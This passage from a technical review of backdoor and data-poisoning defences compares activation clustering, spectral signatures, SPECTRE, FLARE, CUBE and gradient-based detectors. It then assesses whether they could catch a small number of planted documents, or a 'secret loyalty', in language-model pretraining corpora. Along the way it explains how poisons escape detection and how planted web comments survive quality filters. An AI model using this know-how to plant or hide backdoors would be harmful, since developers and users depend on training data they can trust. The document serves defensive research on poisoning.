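With exclusionary reclassification, the ratio was at most 0.13 for every poisoned class and at least 3.5 for every clean one, so the default threshold of 1 sorted all of them correctly. For the six single-digit classes, the new network assigned 90% to 98% of the removed poisons to their source class. Chen and colleagues judged this the best of the three tests, but it requires training another network for the suspect groups.

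Later descriptions of the method often use a test that takes less computation. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a threshold on the silhouette score, and Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe a test based on relative cluster size. A poor score for activation clustering may therefore be due as much to the choice of test as to the clustering.

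### Reading a cluster by its words

Chen and colleagues also wanted a person to be able to check a suspect group before deleting it. For images, they averaged the pictures in each group or arranged them in a mosaic. A mosaic of one group from the speed-limit class showed stop signs with stickers on them.

For the film reviews, they used *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a statistical method that finds sets of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same texts. They left out words common across the whole dataset so that the differences between the groups stood out. In the larger group, with 4,798 reviews, the topics included words such as "bad", "dull" and "never". In the smaller group, with 479, the made-up word came first in both topics, followed by words such as "good", "fun" and "funny".

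The smaller group therefore showed two signs of poisoning. Its reviews shared an unexplained word, and they were full of praise although every one had a negative label. A person who then opened a few of them would find lines such as "Best indie of the year, so far", followed by the made-up word.

This is an early case of identifying poison by what the members of a cluster have in common. It was an easy case, because a made-up word that appears in 9% of the negative reviews would stand out in a plain word count, without clustering. The mismatch between the reviews' praise and their negative labels is a more general clue, because it would remain if the trigger varied from one review to the next. However, this clue is only available when the training data has labels.

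### Mixed classes and several sources

A class with natural subgroups could mislead the method, because 2-means might split the class by subgroup instead of separating the poisoned images from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, called "7+", and planting marked 6s in it. The method still put 99.93% of the images in the right group.

When poisons come from several sources, 2-means might also wrongly separate one kind of poison from another. Chen and colleagues tested this by planting marked 4s, 5s and 6s together in the 7+ class, and accuracy was 99.9%. It was 99.97% with 7s, 8s and 9s planted among the zeros, and 100% with stop signs and speed limit signs planted among the warning signs.

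They explain these results by the labels used in training. To tell 6s from the 7+ class, the network had to learn features that separate the two, and a successful backdoor leaves that ability intact. Marked 6s therefore still resemble other 6s in the last hidden layer. The network did not need to separate 7s from 8s, because both had the same label. A plot of the activations supports this account. The poisons lay together near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another.

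The same explanation may apply to the "pets" test of spectral signatures, where the network had no need to distinguish cats from dogs. In both studies the labels helped detection, because training on them led the network to amplify some differences and ignore others. Success with a merged class is therefore weak evidence that these methods would work on data whose varied subjects nobody has labelled.

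Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to avoid the separation without controlling the training process. But Guo and colleagues later reported that subtle triggers often leave the two groups poorly separated, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) found that the method failed to isolate poisons without triggers.

### How the two methods compare

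Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need class labels and a network that has already learned the backdoor. Spectral signatures also needs an upper limit on the poison fraction, and setting it too high removes many clean examples. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, includes both methods in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module. Its default settings for spectral signatures, a 33% limit and a multiplier of 1.5, would discard about half of every class.

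Activation clustering can split a class and apply exclusionary reclassification without such a limit, but the size test needs one and the silhouette test needs a cut-off. Both tests also assume that poisoned examples are the minority in their class.

The spectral signatures method scores every example, so a defender can remove more or fewer examples without repeating the analysis. Activation clustering instead splits each class into two groups and marks the class as clean or suspect. The defender can then leave clean classes untouched and inspect the suspect group as a whole, but has no ranking to use if the split is wrong.

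Exclusionary reclassification also shows which class the poisons came from, so the defender can correct their labels and keep them in the training set. Chen and colleagues did this with a digit classifier trained on 33% poison. Its error rate on a mix of clean and marked test images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6%. The repair took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

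Tamang combined the two outputs by averaging each image's spectral rank with its cluster flag. This raised AUROC above that of the spectral ranking alone, to 0.968 with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned and to 0.963 with 5%. The flags add information about which class contains the poison, which a ranking within each class doesn't provide. With 10% of the set poisoned, clustering flagged no images, and the combined score stayed near chance.

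## When do poisoned examples fail to form a group of their own?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering work only if the trained network represents poisons as a cluster apart from the clean examples of their class, and each unpoisoned class as a single cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this assumption *latent separability* in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The methods miss poisons that mix with the clean examples, and they raise false alarms when a clean class splits in two.

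Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that poisoned examples will form a separate group, because it rewards a network only for producing the right labels. Researchers came to rely on this separation because they kept observing it.

### Why poisons usually stand apart

Qi and colleagues present two explanations as heuristics. One is that the trigger signal is dominant. A marked picture of a plane still looks like a plane, so to label it "bird", the network must learn a response to the mark that is strong enough to outweigh everything that suggests a plane. This response moves the marked pictures away from the real birds.

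The other explanation is a *shortcut*, a simple rule that fits the labels without using the content of the picture. The network learns to recognise birds from the clean images and separately learns to label marked images "bird". These two tasks have little in common, so the network need not represent their examples alike.

On both accounts, the poisons separate because the trigger alone determines the label. If the label also depended on the rest of the picture, the network's response to the trigger could be weaker and the two tasks would overlap. The poisons also need to move in roughly the same direction, which is likely if they share a trigger and less likely if their triggers vary.

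### How variety weakens the signal

The formula for the spectral signature shows how much variety matters. In the earlier example, 5% of the data was poisoned and the squared distance ‖Δ‖² was 120. The gap added 5.7 to the variance along one direction, while ordinary variation added at most 1.

Now suppose the poisons split into k equal groups, each as far from the clean average as before but in directions at right angles to one another. Each group makes up a share ε/k of the pool, so it adds this much along its own direction:

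(ε/k)(1 − ε/k)‖Δ‖² ≈ (ε/k)‖Δ‖²

Each group adds a variance of about 1.5 when there are 4 groups, and 0.3 when there are 20. Some ordinary difference between examples will then probably account for more variance than any group of poisons, and the top direction will follow that difference instead. To meet the condition of Tran and colleagues on its own, each of the 20 groups would need to lie about 49σ from the clean examples, compared with 11σ if all the poisons formed a single group.

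2-means fails for a similar reason. Splitting off one of the 20 groups accounts for a variance of only 0.3. Splitting off all the poisons together accounts for the same amount, because their different directions nearly cancel in the average. Cutting the clean examples in half accounts for about 0.64, so 2-means does that instead.

Each poison is still 11σ from the clean average, but whether a defender can use this depends on the number of dimensions. If clean data are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions, their squared distance from the centre averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Being 11σ away adds about 120 (11²) to a poison's squared distance. This makes it a clear outlier in 64 dimensions, where the standard deviation is about 11, but is hardly noticeable in 4,096 dimensions, where it is about 91. A score that adds up deviations in many directions,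 as SPECTRE's does, can therefore still catch varied poisons if it works in few dimensions and first equalises the clean data's variance across them.

Varied poisons may still have something in common. Suppose that half of the squared distance of 120 comes from a component that every poison shares. That component adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 60 ≈ 2.9 to the variance, however many groups there are. To push its contribution below 1, an attacker would have to reduce the shared part from 60 to about 21. Variety alone therefore hides poisons only when they share little that the clean examples lack. A common label doesn't help the defender, because the clean examples in the class have it too.

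### Poisons built to avoid separation

Qi and colleagues tested whether poisons could avoid separation when the attacker controls only the data. They planted 150 poisons in one class of CIFAR-10, about 3% of the class and 0.3% of the training set. They compared six established attacks with two new ones, designed so that the network could not predict the label from the trigger alone and had to keep using the ordinary content of the image. The table shows the share of poisons that four defences removed, averaged over three runs. SCAn is a 2021 method that models a class's identity separately from the variation within the class.

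| Defence | Six established attacks | First evasive attack | Second evasive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the network was retrained, the established attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. The two evasive attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time, compared with 77% and 98% with no defence.

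Silhouette scores were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the established attacks, but 0.11 and 0.09 for the evasive ones. Qi and colleagues calculated them using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a defender doesn't have.

Activation clustering was already unreliable against the established attacks. It removed every poison in one attack, none in two, and about a third in the other three. These are averages over three runs, so where the figure is about a third, it probably found the poisons in one run and missed them in the other two. The poisons made up only 3% of their class, so few that 2-means could split the clean examples into two groups instead of separating out the poisons.

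Two further experiments test the calculation about variety. When Qi and colleagues kept the varied triggers of the first evasive attack but let the trigger determine the label, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisons, and the attack success rate after retraining fell to 9%. In the corresponding version of the second attack, which used four different triggers, SPECTRE removed 95%, spectral signatures removed 63%, and activation clustering removed none. These results agree with the calculation, since variety most weakened the methods that look for one direction or one split. The network had only 64 numbers in its last hidden layer, which should have helped SPECTRE. Variety alone was therefore not enough to evade SPECTRE, the strongest defence. The attacks also had to stop the trigger from dominating, as the two explanations of latent separability predict.

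Evading detection made the attack less effective. As Qi and colleagues made the trigger less decisive in the first attack, the share of poisons that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, but the attack's success rate without a defense also fell, from 89% to 74%. Making the trigger even less decisive lowered the success rate to 57%.

The advantage also shrank as the poisons became more numerous. When Qi and colleagues increased their number from 50 to 1,000, the defences caught many more of them towards the upper end. They explain that a pattern repeated so often becomes statistically conspicuous, so the network still learns a strong response to it. This doesn't help defenders much if an attack needs only a few hundred poisons. But using few poisons wasn't enough on its own to evade detection, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of them when an established attack used only 50.

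The results varied with the data and the network. On traffic signs, SPECTRE removed no poisons in three of four established attacks, so its failure against the evasive attacks there is only weak evidence that they evade detection. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 59% and 53% of the poisons from the two evasive attacks when tested on a different network, compared with 13% and 10% on the original network. The two attacks are counterexamples to latent separability, but they don't show how often it fails in practice.

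When Qi and colleagues used labels marking which images were poisoned to fit the best flat boundary between the evasive poisons and the clean images, the two distributions still differed, though much less than in the established attacks. A defender without those labels has to find the boundary from the shape of the data, which helped little here. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove the remaining difference.

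### Correctly labelled poisons

An earlier attack defeated spectral signatures with poisons that had correct labels and no visible trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) trained binary classifiers on ten pairs of image categories. For each pair, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target category. They specified the target category for the defence, which removed the 135 images it scored highest. It found no poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

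Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisons, and the method caught fewer than that in nine pairs. In most pairs, the poisons lay closer to the centre along the top direction than the more unusual clean images did.

This failure probably had more to do with the training method than with the correct labels. Correct labels alone can't explain it, because in tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures removed 94% of the poisons in another attack with correctly labelled images. Saha and colleagues started from a trained network and adjusted only its final layer, so the network's representations couldn't change in response to the poisons. Training therefore couldn't amplify the trigger, and that amplification is what usually produces a spectral signature. Many developers adapt existing models in this way, so the failure matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence about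 networks trained from scratch.

### Looking in every layer

These failures may occur because the defences use the wrong layer. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that some poisoned images separate from clean ones in the early or middle layers but not in the last hidden layer, which activation clustering uses. The best layer depended on the attack.

FLARE therefore starts with all the hidden layers. For each image, it takes the most unusual value from every feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces), puts these values on a common scale and joins them into one long representation. It then reduces the representations to fewer dimensions and splits the whole dataset into two clusters by density. Clean images would normally cluster by class, so FLARE drops the last few layers, where the classes are furthest apart, until the clean images form a single cluster.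 It flags the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of densities, on the assumption that a shared trigger makes the poisoned images cluster tightly.

On CIFAR-10, FLARE detected at least 95% of the poisons in 21 of 22 attacks and 81% in the other, with false-alarm rates below 0.3%. Activation clustering detected at least 90% in 6 of the attacks and less than 1% in the other 16. In most of those 16, the poisons were spread over all the classes, so no class contained a conspicuous group. FLARE clusters examples from all the classes together, but the network it examines was still trained on labels.

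Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE on the second evasive attack, where it detected 92% of the poisons with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, they poisoned 10% of the training set, compared with 0.3% in the original experiments. Qi and colleagues found that their attacks lose their advantage as the number of poisons grows, so this result doesn't show that FLARE would catch the rare poisons that defeated SPECTRE.

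*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through the network and measures, at each layer, how close it lies to examples of the class the network assigns it. Layers that separate the classes well get more weight. Against the two evasive attacks on CIFAR-10, its F1 scores were 94% and 93%, compared with 69% and 79% for an earlier version without the weights and the class-by-class comparison. But the method needs 200 trusted clean examples per class, and Mo and colleagues used it to screen inputs to a finished model. Half of their test inputs were poisoned, and they set the method to flag about 5% of clean ones. At those rates, a training set of 50,000 images with 150 poisons would yield about 140 correct detections and 2,500 false alarms.

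Other defences act during training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) trains a network to learn the features of poisoned and clean examples in separate branches. When the researchers made poisons resemble clean images in the network's features, this defence cut the attack success rate from 81% to 2%. They suggest that the resemblance was hard to carry over to a model trained without the attacker's objective, which makes this a weaker test than one using poisons that prevent separation in ordinary training. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still relies on latent separability, using two clusters in a model's representations to recover clean examples that an earlier stage of its defence had set aside as suspect.

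### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

These replies replace one assumption about poisons with another. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can avoid making such an assumption. Their co-author Mądry is one of the inventors of spectral signatures.

Their argument starts from robust statistics, which can find planted points because it relies on assumptions about the clean data, such as that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, a trigger is just another feature of some images, like a hat or a grassy background. Searching for an unknown trigger then means searching for features in general, and nothing in the data marks one of them as planted.

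Khaddaj and colleagues support this with two examples. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. A network trained on the data was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in another picture. But an ordinary dataset could plausibly contain many cats in hats. The researchers also found that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains a backdoor that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a network trained on ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

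The argument is sound for cases like the hats. If an honest photographer and an attacker could produce the same dataset, any method that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for both. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this limit on what a defender can guarantee, but they don't prove a theorem about typical attacks. Many real poisoned examples are ones an honest source would rarely produce, such as photos of stickered stop signs that are labeled "speed limit". The argument also doesn't cover defenders who know where each example came from or have trusted data for comparison.

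The tennis ball is a weaker example, because it shows that an attacker can exploit a feature nobody planted. A defender who wants a robust model may care about both kinds of feature, but one looking for tampering needs to tell them apart, and the images don't record the attacker's intent. Cryptography doesn't supply the missing theorem either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives formal results on undetectability, but they cover a malicious trainer with a secret key, not someone who only contributes data.

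Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender should choose an assumption tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset among features that appear in the same number of examples. To define strength, let g(k) be the average margin by which the network favours the given label on examples with a feature, when k other training examples have that feature. The strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such example. An effective backdoor must raise this margin a great deal between zero poisoned examples and the full number, so its strength must be large at some point in between.

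To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and calculated how much each training example raised or lowered the output on every other example. Poisoned examples raise the output on one another, so the method searches for the sets of examples that do this most. It still looks for a group, but it groups examples by their effects in training rather than by where their representations lie.

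They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with both mislabelled and correctly labelled poisons. The estimated strength picked out the poisons with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven settings. The AUROC was only 0.61 in the eighth, where the half of the data used to train each network already contained so many poisons that one more made no difference. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. The method therefore also depends on choosing a suitable amount of data, and a defender who doesn't know the number of poisons can't easily check that choice.

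Removing the most suspicious examples and retraining brought accuracy on images with the trigger to within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images in all eight settings. In one setting, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, while spectral signatures raised it to 31% and activation clustering left it at 20%. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival defence, which assumes that poisons don't improve accuracy on clean examples, did slightly better in six of the settings but reached only 71% on images with the trigger in another.

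Khaddaj and colleagues did not test their method on the evasive poisons. Those backdoors were still effective, which favours the method, but making a trigger less decisive might also weaken the trigger relative to natural features. Some natural features are also strong. For example, a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a network's accuracy on that breed, so the method could mistake them for poison. The method also requires training 100,000 networks per setting, which is feasible for small photographs but not for a large language model.

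## Do the two methods carry over to documents without labels?

Between them, the two methods rely on class labels, a model trained on the suspect data, a limit on the poison fraction and retraining. Web text comes with none of these. Fendley and colleagues observe that researchers took their vocabulary for poisoning from work on classifiers, and that it doesn't fully fit text generators. For instance, someone attacking a classifier changes an example's label, but web pages don't have labels.

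### What could take the place of each ingredient

Labels are the hardest to replace because they serve three purposes. They narrow the search to one class, they make the trigger worth learning because it predicts the label by itself, and they let a person notice that a review full of praise is labeled negative. A document's topic or source can also narrow the search. For example, a defender could examine all documents about AI systems together, or all text from comment sections. Nothing in web text serves the other two purposes as neatly. A language model learns to predict the next token, so every token acts as a label for the text before it. If activation clustering used these tokens as classes, it would have tens of thousands of them, and each page would belong to hundreds.

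A developer doesn't have a model trained on the suspect data until after the training run that the search was meant to protect. To get one sooner, the developer could train a small model on the same data first. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted the gibberish backdoor at every model size tested, so a small model could reveal a backdoor that simple, though perhaps not a broad loyalty. The developer could instead use embeddings from a separate encoder, which take little compute to produce, but that encoder hasn't learned to react to the trigger.

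The limit on ε matters because spectral signatures removes 1.5 times that share of the documents. In a corpus of 260 million documents, a limit of 5% would discard about 20 million. A limit of one in a million would discard only 390, but then the ranking would have to be almost perfect. A defender also can't easily infer ε from the damage to the model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupting a share ε of the training text raised perplexity by roughly C·εᵃ. Both C and a changed with model size and training time, and measuring the rise required a matching model trained on clean text.

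Retraining a large model to check each suspect group isn't feasible, but scoring every document once may be. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report taking 20 to 50 milliseconds to score each example with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 260 million documents would take one machine 60 to 150 days, or a hundred machines about a day. Long web pages would take longer than the questions and answers in that test.

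### How labels raise the poison fraction

In CIFAR-10, 250 poisons make up 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of their class. Splitting the data by label therefore raises ε, the poisoned fraction, tenfold before detection begins. Tran and colleagues' condition requires a squared distance of 6σ²/ε between the clean and poisoned averages, so the split reduces the required distance from 35σ to 11σ.

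The same condition gives a rough idea of the problem in web text. The figures below are calculated, not measured, and assume 250 poisoned documents, 1,000 tokens per document, and the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model.

| Documents examined together | Number | ε | Sufficient distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 260 million | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2,500σ |
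| The 9.3% that a broad AI filter flags | 24 million | about 1 in 100,000 | about 760σ |
| Documents about AI, if they make up 0.1% | 260,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 79σ |
| Documents on one claim | 5,000 | 5% | 11σ |

The 9.3% comes from the deliberately broad filter that Tice and colleagues used, and the 0.1% is an assumption about a much narrower one. Each row also assumes that all 250 poisons end up in the pool. A narrow filter that misses half of them loses part of its advantage over the broad one.

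No plausible group of documents lies 2,500 standard deviations from the rest, but the condition allows for the worst case, so a much weaker signal might still be detectable. If clean documents are normally distributed along the direction that separates them from the poisons, then out of 260 million clean documents, fewer than one should lie more than 6 standard deviations above the average. Nearly all poisons centred at 8 standard deviations would lie above that point.

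That direction is hard to find. At 8σ, the poisons add only about 0.00006 to a variance of 1, which is less than the chance error in measuring a variance from 260 million documents. The clean variation is also very uneven. Halder and colleagues cite research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which the spectrum of the activations fell off as a power law. A few directions therefore hold much of the variance, and the top direction will almost certainly be one of these rather than the poisons' direction. Whitening, as in SPECTRE, would even out the clean variation, but the poisons would still be only 250 of the 260 million documents.

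### What text representations group by

Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so that related texts get similar embeddings. Texts on the same topic therefore tend to have similar embeddings, even if they make opposing claims. An essay that calls AI systems trustworthy and one that calls them treacherous may have embeddings closer to each other than to that of a recipe. Language, genre and style also affect the embedding, though how much depends on the encoder.

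A language model's activations are used to predict the next token. Language, topic, genre and style help with that throughout a document, while a claim may matter for only a few sentences. Activations averaged over the whole document will therefore mostly reflect features that persist throughout it.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence about style in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They added triggers to sentences from film reviews and used a separate encoder to compare each sentence with its original, on a scale where 100 means identical. Inserting a rare word barely changed the encoding, with a similarity of 93, and inserting a sentence gave 84. Similarity fell to 66 when they recast the text in a set grammatical form, and to 59 when they rewrote it in a set style. The larger drops may partly reflect changes in meaning, which Cui and colleagues used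 the score to measure.

Fine-tuned language models can also divide clean text into groups. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) plotted the last-layer representations of the open model Llama-2-7B on a poisoned set of trivia questions. The clean examples formed two clusters some distance apart, and so did the poisoned ones. Treating every small cluster as poison would have discarded many clean questions.

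### Alike in style, or alike in topic

Narrowing the pool by topic raises ε only if the poisons share a topic. If an attacker plants 250 documents with the same distinctive tone and spreads them evenly over 50 topics of equal size, each topic gets five, and ε is the same within each topic as in the whole corpus. To find them, the defender would first have to remove the differences in topic, for example by subtracting the topic's average embedding from each document's embedding, and then look for a shared style. This works only if the style is rare. If the attacker wrote the documents with a popular chatbot, they will resemble other text on the web written with it.

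Now suppose the 250 poisoned documents all concern AI systems but include forum posts, short stories, manuals and news reports. An embedding places them together, along with the 260,000 other documents about AI. Differences in genre could then hide the poisons, as they did in the film-review example for SPECTRE. If the poisons again lie 8 standard deviations away in their own direction, they add only 0.06 to a variance of 1. In a pool of 5,000 documents they would add 3, which whitening could reveal. Clustering by topic can therefore narrow the pool as labels did, but nearly all the documents in the resulting AI cluster would be clean.

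### CUBE: clustering text with labels

Cui and colleagues also built CUBE, a clustering defence for text classifiers. It follows the pattern of activation clustering with newer tools:

1. Train the classifier on the suspect data and record the last-layer representation of each text.
2. Reduce each representation to 10 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster the points with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know how many there are.
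4. Keep the largest cluster for each label and discard everything else.

They tested it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data. The last column shows the rate after removing exactly the poisoned examples. This rate is above zero because the classifier also makes ordinary mistakes.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | After CUBE | After perfect removal |
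|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24% | 15% |
| Grammatical form | 86% | 46% | 32% |
| Writing style | 77% | 22% | 29% |

CUBE reduced the success of all four attacks with little loss of accuracy. Under four other defences, most of which look for suspicious words, the attacks based on grammar and style still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Grouping by representation can therefore catch poisons that share no particular word. However, this result depends on labels, because training on labels made the classifier react to grammar or style.

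CUBE does much worse when poisons are rare. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), poisons made up 0.3% of the same film-review data, or roughly 20 sentences. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and the strongest attack still worked 92% of the time. Even 0.3% is about 3,000 times the density of 250 documents in the 260-billion-token corpus.

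CUBE has a different weakness in text generation. Because free-form answers have no class labels, it discards clean examples along with the poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues adapted it to Llama-2-7B and four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of the data poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 12 tests, but its F1 score was only 25% to 70%, so it must have discarded between about 19% and 69% of the training data to remove the poisoned 10%. On one dataset, the share of clean questions the model answered correctly fell from about 47% to 38%.

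### Clustering gradients instead

Wu and colleagues got better results by clustering *gradients*. An example's gradient describes how small changes to the model's parameters would alter the model's error on that example. A defender can compute it from the original model, before training on the suspect data, so this method doesn't need a model that has already learned the backdoor.

Their method, GraCeFul, uses the gradient of the output layer, which turns the last representation into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers for each example. GraCeFul keeps the table's broad patterns, reduces them to 32 values, splits the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. In the same 12 tests, it found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples, with F1 scores of 93% to 100%, and the attack success rate fell to zero every time. It took 40 minutes on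 one dataset, compared with 114 for CUBE. The choice of layer mattered here too, as attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time when the method used gradients from the first layer.

The form of the gradient helps to explain these scores. For the output layer, Zhao and colleagues write it as

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ

where pₜ is the model's predicted probabilities for the token at position t, eₜ marks the token that actually appears there, and hₜ is the representation at that point. Each token of the answer contributes one term. In these tests, the planted behaviour was to end the answer with one fixed sentence, so all the poisons shared a run of very similar terms. Documents that make the same claim in different words would share far fewer.

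Zhao and colleagues dispense with clustering when they score examples. Their method, GradSentry, scores each example by how evenly its gradient spreads over different directions. It takes the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score is 0 when one direction holds everything and 1 when all 16 hold equal shares. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. At a 10% poisoning rate, the method found all the poisoned examples in 16 tests. Its F1 score was about 97% or more on three datasets but only 70% to 73% on the fourth, where many clean examples also scored high.

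Zhao and colleagues then varied the poison fraction from 1% to 90%. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, GradSentry's average F1 score was 82%, well above the scores of CUBE and GraCeFul. When more than half was poisoned, GradSentry averaged 99%, while the two clustering methods scored 50% or less. They conclude that clustering works poorly when poisons are too sparse to form a stable cluster or when they are the majority.

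Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores of poisons to the double task of preserving normal behaviour and learning the backdoor. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the formula, is that the score may partly measure length. A short answer gives a sum of only a few terms, which can spread over only a few directions. Clean answers to such questions are usually short, and the planted sentence made the poisoned ones longer. If the score does partly measure length, it would help little with web pages, which nearly all run to hundreds of tokens. Zhao and colleagues say that using their method in pretraining needs further investigation.

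Fendley and colleagues distinguish planted behaviours that produce a fixed output from those whose output only has to meet a condition, such as containing an insult. The tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry used a fixed output. A planted loyalty would at most produce outputs that meet a condition, and it might not produce any recognisable output.

### Poisons with no trigger

Improta tested the two classic methods on a task without labels or triggers. The models learned to write short Python programs from descriptions, and the poisons paired ordinary descriptions with working but insecure code. The poisons therefore shared a flaw, but no word, style or topic set them apart. The training set had about 1,200 examples, and Improta raised the poison fraction in steps from 5% to 20%.

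At 20% poison, the best F1 scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, while flagging every example would have scored 0.33. In its best run, spectral signatures raised far fewer false alarms than flagging everything would, since half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned examples. At 5% poison, its F1 score was between 0.07 and 0.19, depending on the model. Activation clustering was unstable on clean data, where one version flagged 1% of the examples and another flagged 61%.

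A program that checks code for known security flaws, one example at a time, did better than both, with an F1 score that rose from 0.40 at 5% poison to 0.70 at 20%. Checking examples individually worked better here because the harm was visible in each one to a checker that knew what to look for. The models were small by current standards, and the one that wrote the worst code also gave the worst detection scores, so a stronger model might separate the poisons better.

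### What ordinary filtering removes

Developers filter web text heavily before training, but for quality rather than safety. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would pass such filters. They inserted short comments into stored copies of web pages and ran the altered pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

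About 3.4% of the crawled pages had comment sections, and the software that extracts text from a page kept 72% of the inserted comments. Rules about length, symbols and repetition then passed 29% of the pages, a check for English passed 40% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47% of the rest, so the filters together passed 5.5%. Multiplied together, these rates imply that if someone planted a comment on every page with a comment section, 0.13% of all crawled pages would get through with a planted comment. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

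The filters removed most of the planted text, but also most of the clean text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so filtering would lower the poison fraction among such pages by only about a quarter. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, which is unsurprising because the same comment under two different articles doesn't make the pages duplicates.

Comments also make clustering harder. The planted ones averaged about 38 words, or roughly 5% of a 1,000-token page. If a page's embedding were the average over its tokens, such a comment would shift it only a twentieth as far as filling the whole page with the same claim would. The defender could embed comments separately from articles. If the poison came only through comments, examining only pages with comments would raise ε about thirtyfold.

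Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, with about 300 documents for each. The two artificial kinds, random characters and word-for-word repetition, survived in only 1.2% and 1.0% of documents. In the third kind, the trigger survived in 7% of documents, but the harmful answer next to it survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company or product was better than its rival survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore removes many of the triggers that a word search would find but leaves most of the claims. It probably also evens out differences in style, which would hide poisons that share only a style.

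Planted claims that escape detection can affect a model even when they are rare. Graf and colleagues found that when planted comparisons made up 0.001% of the training tokens, preference for the favoured company or product rose by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. At 0.1%, it rose by about 19 points or more at every model size. Each experiment used only 40 distinct planted texts, which must have been repeated many times, so a search for repeated passages would probably have found them. An attacker could avoid this by paraphrasing each copy.

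### Does a loyalty need more documents?

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that serious poisoning probably requires many more than 250 documents. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and the response, and the model learns to link them. With a secret loyalty, the attacker chooses only a goal, so the model has to learn who the principal is and what would serve that principal in many situations, including ones that no planted document describes. It also has to judge when acting would be too risky. Learning all this should take more examples, which would give filters more chances to catch some of them, and small traces of suspicious text would matter less.

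The essay calls the size of this effect uncertain and cites findings in which models acquired surprisingly broad goals from little data. It gives less weight to a second argument, that each document would look more suspicious because it would have to promote the principal. Phantom Transfer showed that a model can pick up a sentiment about something from text that never mentions it.

Nobody has planted a broad loyalty, so there is no direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor in computer-using agents survived post-training with about half a million poisoned documents but not with 250. This fits the argument, but the amount needed could be anywhere between those two numbers, and post-training may explain the difference better than the complexity of the behaviour does. The results on company preferences support the argument less. After instruction tuning,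 the largest model's preference was only 2 to 3 points above normal, whether the planted text had made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Using a hundred times as much poison gave the attacker no clear lasting benefit, so the number of documents may not be what limits such an attack.

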